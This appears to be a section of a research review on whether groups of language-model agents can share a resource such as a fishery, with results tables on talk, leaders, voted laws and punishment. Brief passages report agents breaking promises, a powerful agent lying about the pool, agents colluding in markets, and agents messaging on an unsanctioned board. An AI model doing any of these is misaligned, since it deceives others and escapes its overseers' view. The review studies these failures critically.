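The tax made even the richest household better off, because it left enough water in the river for both farming and fishing. No prompt achieved this with any of the three language models, and at least one household ended in debt every time. Altruistic prompts did not consistently help. In a third version, where language models chose their moves in games they had set up themselves, GPT-OSS-20B left the poorest household with −3,122 under the altruistic prompt and −895 under the selfish one.

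Some failures were more basic than selfishness. The models set up games with only two options, "high" or "low" irrigation. When they had to turn "low" into a number of fields from 0 to 10, they never chose 0, so households with no water kept paying to plant crops that could not grow.

Shi and colleagues conclude that shaping payoffs works better than prompting. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because a solver chose the number of fields in the tax condition, while a language model chose it in the prompt conditions. Even without a tax, the solver left the poorest household better off than any of the prompted models did, so part of the advantage comes from replacing the model. Separating the two effects would require charging the language models the tax and letting them decide how much to irrigate.

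## Adding talk, leaders and rules to groups of learned agents

Groups of language-model agents often exhaust a shared resource, even when patient, self-interested agents would preserve it. Researchers have tried to prevent this by letting the agents talk, elect a leader, make rules or punish one another, and by telling them how they regard each other. Several of these additions make a plentiful resource last longer, but there is much less evidence that they help when the resource cannot supply everyone.

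### Talk

In game theory, cheap talk means messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. It should help most when agents want the same outcome and only need to coordinate on it. The Stag Hunt is the standard example. Hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part, while a hunter who hunts hares alone is sure of a small meal. Everyone hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone hunting hares.

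*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* reports a pilot study of this game with four agents, each running on a different model. Without messages, they never cooperated. When each agent could send a single word beforehand, the cooperation rate was 96.7 per cent. In groups of two pairs from the same model family, messages raised the cooperation rate from 52 to 100 per cent.

Talk also affects how agents play when their interests conflict. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compared play with and without messages in four simple games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents switched actions 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them, and average payoffs rose in every game. But agents that settle on an action may still break their word. In the commons game of *When Agents Lie*, GPT and Claude agents broke more than half of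 their stated commitments.

Bhandary and colleagues credit Piatti and colleagues with showing that conversation can reduce over-use of a shared stock. But in the main results from GovSim, Piatti and colleagues' simulation, all the groups could talk and most still emptied the stock.

### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim's lake-fishing scenario. Eight agents fish for up to six cycles, and after each harvest the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3. Before each harvest, four candidates each propose a plan, and the other four agents elect one of them. The winner also sees what everyone caught and reports on it. The plan is not binding, and each agent still decides privately how much to take.

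Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders lasted 128.6 per cent longer and caught 55.4 per cent more than groups without a leader. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when prompted to be honest. A group that empties the lake immediately catches 100 tons.

| Leader | Average cycles, out of 6 | Runs that lasted all 6 | Total catch, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% | 118 |
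| Elected | 4.5 | 63% | 179 |
| Fixed, average of four types | 3.8 | 53% | 167 |
| Fixed, aims for the group's reward | 5.8 | 90% | 221 |
| Fixed, aims to outdo the others | 1.1 | 0% | 101 |

Elections did better than the average fixed leader only because that average includes bad leaders. An owner who writes the agents' prompts would do better to appoint a leader that cares about the group. Elections make more sense when nobody can check the candidates' motives beforehand. The voters usually favoured candidates that cared about the group, and the most competitive ones often got no votes. But when most candidates were self-interested and the prompts allowed deception, GPT-4o groups with elections lasted 1.8 cycles, no longer than groups without a leader.

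The comparison with leaderless groups doesn't isolate the effect of voting. In a group with elections, the four candidates have assigned attitudes and at least one of them cares about the group, whereas all eight agents in a leaderless group are neutral. A fairer control would keep the same candidates and drop the election. The success of the best fixed leader could also come from either its position as leader or the presence of one considerate agent with a plan.

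Leadership also helped a larger group. Twenty GPT-4.1 agents without a leader emptied the lake in the first cycle of every run, while groups with elected leaders lasted 5.6 cycles on average.

### Laws that agents write

Rehm made the group's decisions binding. As before, each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round. After each harvest, the agents can now propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or remove a member.

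The table shows the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure covers 40 runs. A run counts as a success even if the agents voted a member out.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough on average, but shrinking | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five agents in the end | 0% | 2.5% |
| Too little, but agents reason at length | not run | 27.5% |
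| Too little, but a treasury starts with 100 tons | not run | 27.5% |
| Too little, and one agent enacts laws alone | not run | 15% |

With ample fish, survival was higher with laws (30 runs) than without (21 runs), a difference of 22.5 percentage points. This suggests that laws helped, but it is not conclusive. If laws had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21 per cent. Over-fishing was almost as common with laws as without, so the laws may have helped mainly by moving fish to agents that ran short.

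When fish were too scarce, the agents could remove members from the group, but they seldom did. Even at its smallest, the lake can yield 28 tons a round if the group keeps it full. That is enough for four agents, so the group needs to remove only one. The agents proposed many removals, but under majority voting only 3.4 per cent of the proposals passed. Most proposals that named their targets would have removed two or more members at once, which gave several voters a reason to object.

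Agents were far more willing to approve a removal that would happen later. Rehm took one law from the experiment and changed only when its removal clause would take effect. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview showed an agent being removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the ballot named no one. Two thirds of the voters' explanations mentioned the clause, so they had not overlooked it. A coordinator that expects shortages could use this tendency to get agents to agree on emergency rules before anyone knows who will lose out. The same tendency could lead agents to approve a harmful rule whose victims are not yet known.

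Longer reasoning and the treasury produced equal survival rates, but all 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning removed members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. A group of five that keeps the lake full falls at most 7 tons short per round, or 84 tons over the whole game, so the treasury was large enough to save every group. It failed in 29 of the 40 runs because the agents still had to fish sustainably and pass a law to share it out.

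### Voted norms, imitation and punishment

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser kind of rule, a norm that nothing enforces automatically. Agents vote on the norm each round, in ordinary language. They fish a shared stock without being told how their catch affects later payoffs, but they can learn from how others fared and give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. A run ends when the stock collapses, when an agent starves or after 50 rounds.

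Gupta and colleagues tested groups of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B agents after removing the vote on a norm, the information about others that let agents learn from successful neighbours, or both. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only the vote. The average over all conditions was 21.0, which implies about 23 for groups that had both. Voting therefore helped, but learning from successful neighbours seems to have undone part of the benefit. This is plausible because the agent that does best in the short run may be the one that overfishes. Willis and colleagues also found that greed can spread by imitation.

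The benefit of voting depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32.3.

We can't tell from this experiment whether punishment helps language models, because the agents could punish in all four conditions. Gupta and colleagues did isolate its effect in simpler agents that follow fixed rules. Cooperation among those agents declined quickly once they could no longer punish.

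Other evidence on punishment among language models is discouraging. When *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* added a punishment stage to a public-goods game, contributions fell slightly, and agents that gave more were punished more. The models were small, so larger ones might punish more sensibly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round between a group whose members can reward or punish one another and one without sanctions. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reasoning models in that experiment tended to avoid costly punishment and contribute less.

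Punishing others is itself a contribution to the group. The agent that punishes bears the burden, while everyone benefits if the offender behaves better, so a selfish agent leaves the job to others. Agents may also be reluctant to vote for sanctions. *Internal vs. External* (2026) found that groups writing their own constitution tended to avoid punishing members, while an external optimiser searching for good rules adopted punishment. A coordinator that wants sanctions should probably set and carry them out itself.

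### Assigned trust and rivalry

A much simpler remedy is to tell agents what they think of one another. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* did this in GovSim by adding statements to the prompts about how favourably agents regard each other, how far they trust each other's statements, or how readily they follow each other's proposals. It used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and scored each group mainly on how long the resource lasted and how little the agents over-used it.

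In groups of three, positive relations led to clearly higher scores than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But a coordinator would normally compare positive relations with no statements at all, and those results are mixed. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with the statements as without them, Llama often improved, and the other two models sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

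The gain also depended on which pairs of agents the statements covered. For Llama agents told to follow each other's proposals, the score rose by 41 points when the relations formed a chain but by only 0.3 when they formed a tree. Even telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered the score in 11 of the 12 three-agent comparisons. So a prompt that encourages trust is worth testing, but only on the exact model and group that will use it.

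### One agent with more power

Most of these experiments give every agent the same right to take from the resource, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent an advantage in some versions of its game. Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to 12 rounds, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to 120. In the basic game, all four choose at the same time and may take up to 30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that is left. In the final version, only the king sees the size of the pool, and it may lie to the others about it.

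The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted 12 rounds for six of the 11 models, with five runs per entry.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all 11 models, survival fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who may lie.

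Selfishness alone doesn't explain these collapses. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the others take nothing, a king that takes all 120 dollars gets 40 once and nothing afterwards, while one that takes nothing gets 30 every round. A patient, selfish king would therefore preserve the pool until the last round and then empty it. In the surviving GPT-4o and o3 runs, the king did roughly this. The GPT-4o-mini king instead took 96 per cent of what was left in the first round, which destroyed the pool.

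Lack of skill does not fully explain the overuse either, since GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test. An agent can apparently identify a sustainable amount and still take too much once it has the power to do so.

The design follows a laboratory experiment in which James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker also found that unequal power undermined cooperation among people. Their participants played only once, though, so a human king had no future income to protect. The language-model version does not allow talk or sanctions, so it does not show whether the other agents could have restrained the king.

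### Ostrom's principles for human commons

The political scientist Ostrom compared communities that had long managed a fishery, forest or irrigation system with others that had failed. She identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. The experiments on language models cover only some of these principles.

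| Ostrom's principle | Evidence from language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Indirect: a greedy newcomer made GovSim groups collapse more often |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Agents could adapt their laws in Rehm's game, but nobody compared suitable rules with unsuitable ones |
| Users help to make the rules | Tested: longer survival on average in Gupta and colleagues, and in Rehm when fish were ample |
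| Monitoring | Often part of the game, but not tested separately on a stock |
| Graduated sanctions | Not tested; ordinary punishment has not clearly helped |
| Ways to resolve conflicts | Not tested separately from general discussion |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Not tested |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Not tested |

The results agree most clearly with Ostrom on rules made by users. This support is weaker than it seems, because none of these experiments compared a rule the agents chose with the same rule imposed from outside. The benefit might come from having a clear limit, whoever sets it.

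Monitoring should be tested separately. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) would suit such a test because its agents see each other's past catches, can report one another and know who has been banned. Hiding the catches in some runs and disabling the bans in others would show which of the two matters.

Graduated sanctions start small and become harsher with repeated offences. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) writes the sanction at time t as

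Sₜ = f(D₀ + … + Dₜ₋₁),

where Dₖ is 1 if the agent broke the rule in round k and 0 if it did not, and f rises with the total. Like the short punishments described earlier, graduated sanctions limit the damage from false reports. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports over-use in 5 per cent of rounds. If any report ends cooperation permanently, 71 per cent of perfectly honest groups will have stopped cooperating within 24 rounds. With graduated sanctions, the first false report leads only to a warning.

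However, the formula is flawed because the count never falls. If the monitor wrongly reports a particular honest agent in 5 per cent of rounds, that agent reaches its fourth recorded offence after 80 rounds on average, so old offences should expire.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes graduated sanctions for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to bans. It notes that, unlike people, agents that keep no memory between sessions cannot learn from a warning, so the sanction has to limit the damage directly or prompt the operator to fix the agent. A malfunctioning agent needs quarantine and repair instead of punishment. For agents without memory, a coordinator may have to start with a mild rate limit where a human community would start with a warning.

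### When cooperation becomes collusion

The arrangements that protect a lake's fish would also work for a cartel. A limit on catches works like a limit on output, and punishing overfishing works like punishing a seller for cutting its price. Faulkner and colleagues warn that agents with elected leaders could collude if they manage real resources.

Removing the message channel is not a complete solution. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents colluded or divided up a market without being told to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, so a coordinator cannot assume that agents will act separately.

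A better safeguard is to restrict what agents can decide together. In Rehm's game, software rejects any law that changes something outside a fixed list. A cloud provider could similarly let agents vote on how to share computing time but not on bids or prices. It could also record their messages and check whether people outside the group are worse off. This would not stop secret agreements, but it would keep the official rules from enforcing them.

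### Choosing a remedy

The coordinator should first check whether one agent can take everything. If so, limiting each agent's use will probably help more than a vote or a discussion. Replacing a king with a boss in effect adds such a limit, and it roughly halved the loss of survival. If software can enforce limits that keep total use sustainable, the coordinator may not need the agents to cooperate.

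When supply is ample and the agents mainly need to agree on a safe limit, a short discussion or a vote is a reasonable first choice. When supply will fall short, the group needs a reserve and a rule for sharing it, preferably before the shortage begins. Agents may also have to reduce their demand. If their jobs can wait, a coordinator can pause the agents in turn, which is much less drastic than removing one permanently.

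Conversation is practical for a handful of agents. Faulkner and colleagues limited each discussion to 50 messages, too few for every agent in a group of 256 to speak once. The voting method of Gupta and colleagues needs two model calls per agent each round, or 512 for a group that size, but agents do not have to read a long conversation. A leader with a published plan is another option, but the largest group in the leadership experiment had 20 agents. For hundreds of agents, automatic limits or charges are safer than assuming, without tests, that these results still hold.

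If the coordinator can see what each agent takes, it can apply graduated rate limits to those that exceed their share. Letting the agents punish each other is riskier, because language models have used punishment badly. If the coordinator can see only total use, it can't tell which agents are taking too much, so it has to control access directly, for example with keys that stop working once an agent has used its allowance. Agents can still vote on a norm for how much to take, but the norm doesn't protect honest agents from one that ignores it.
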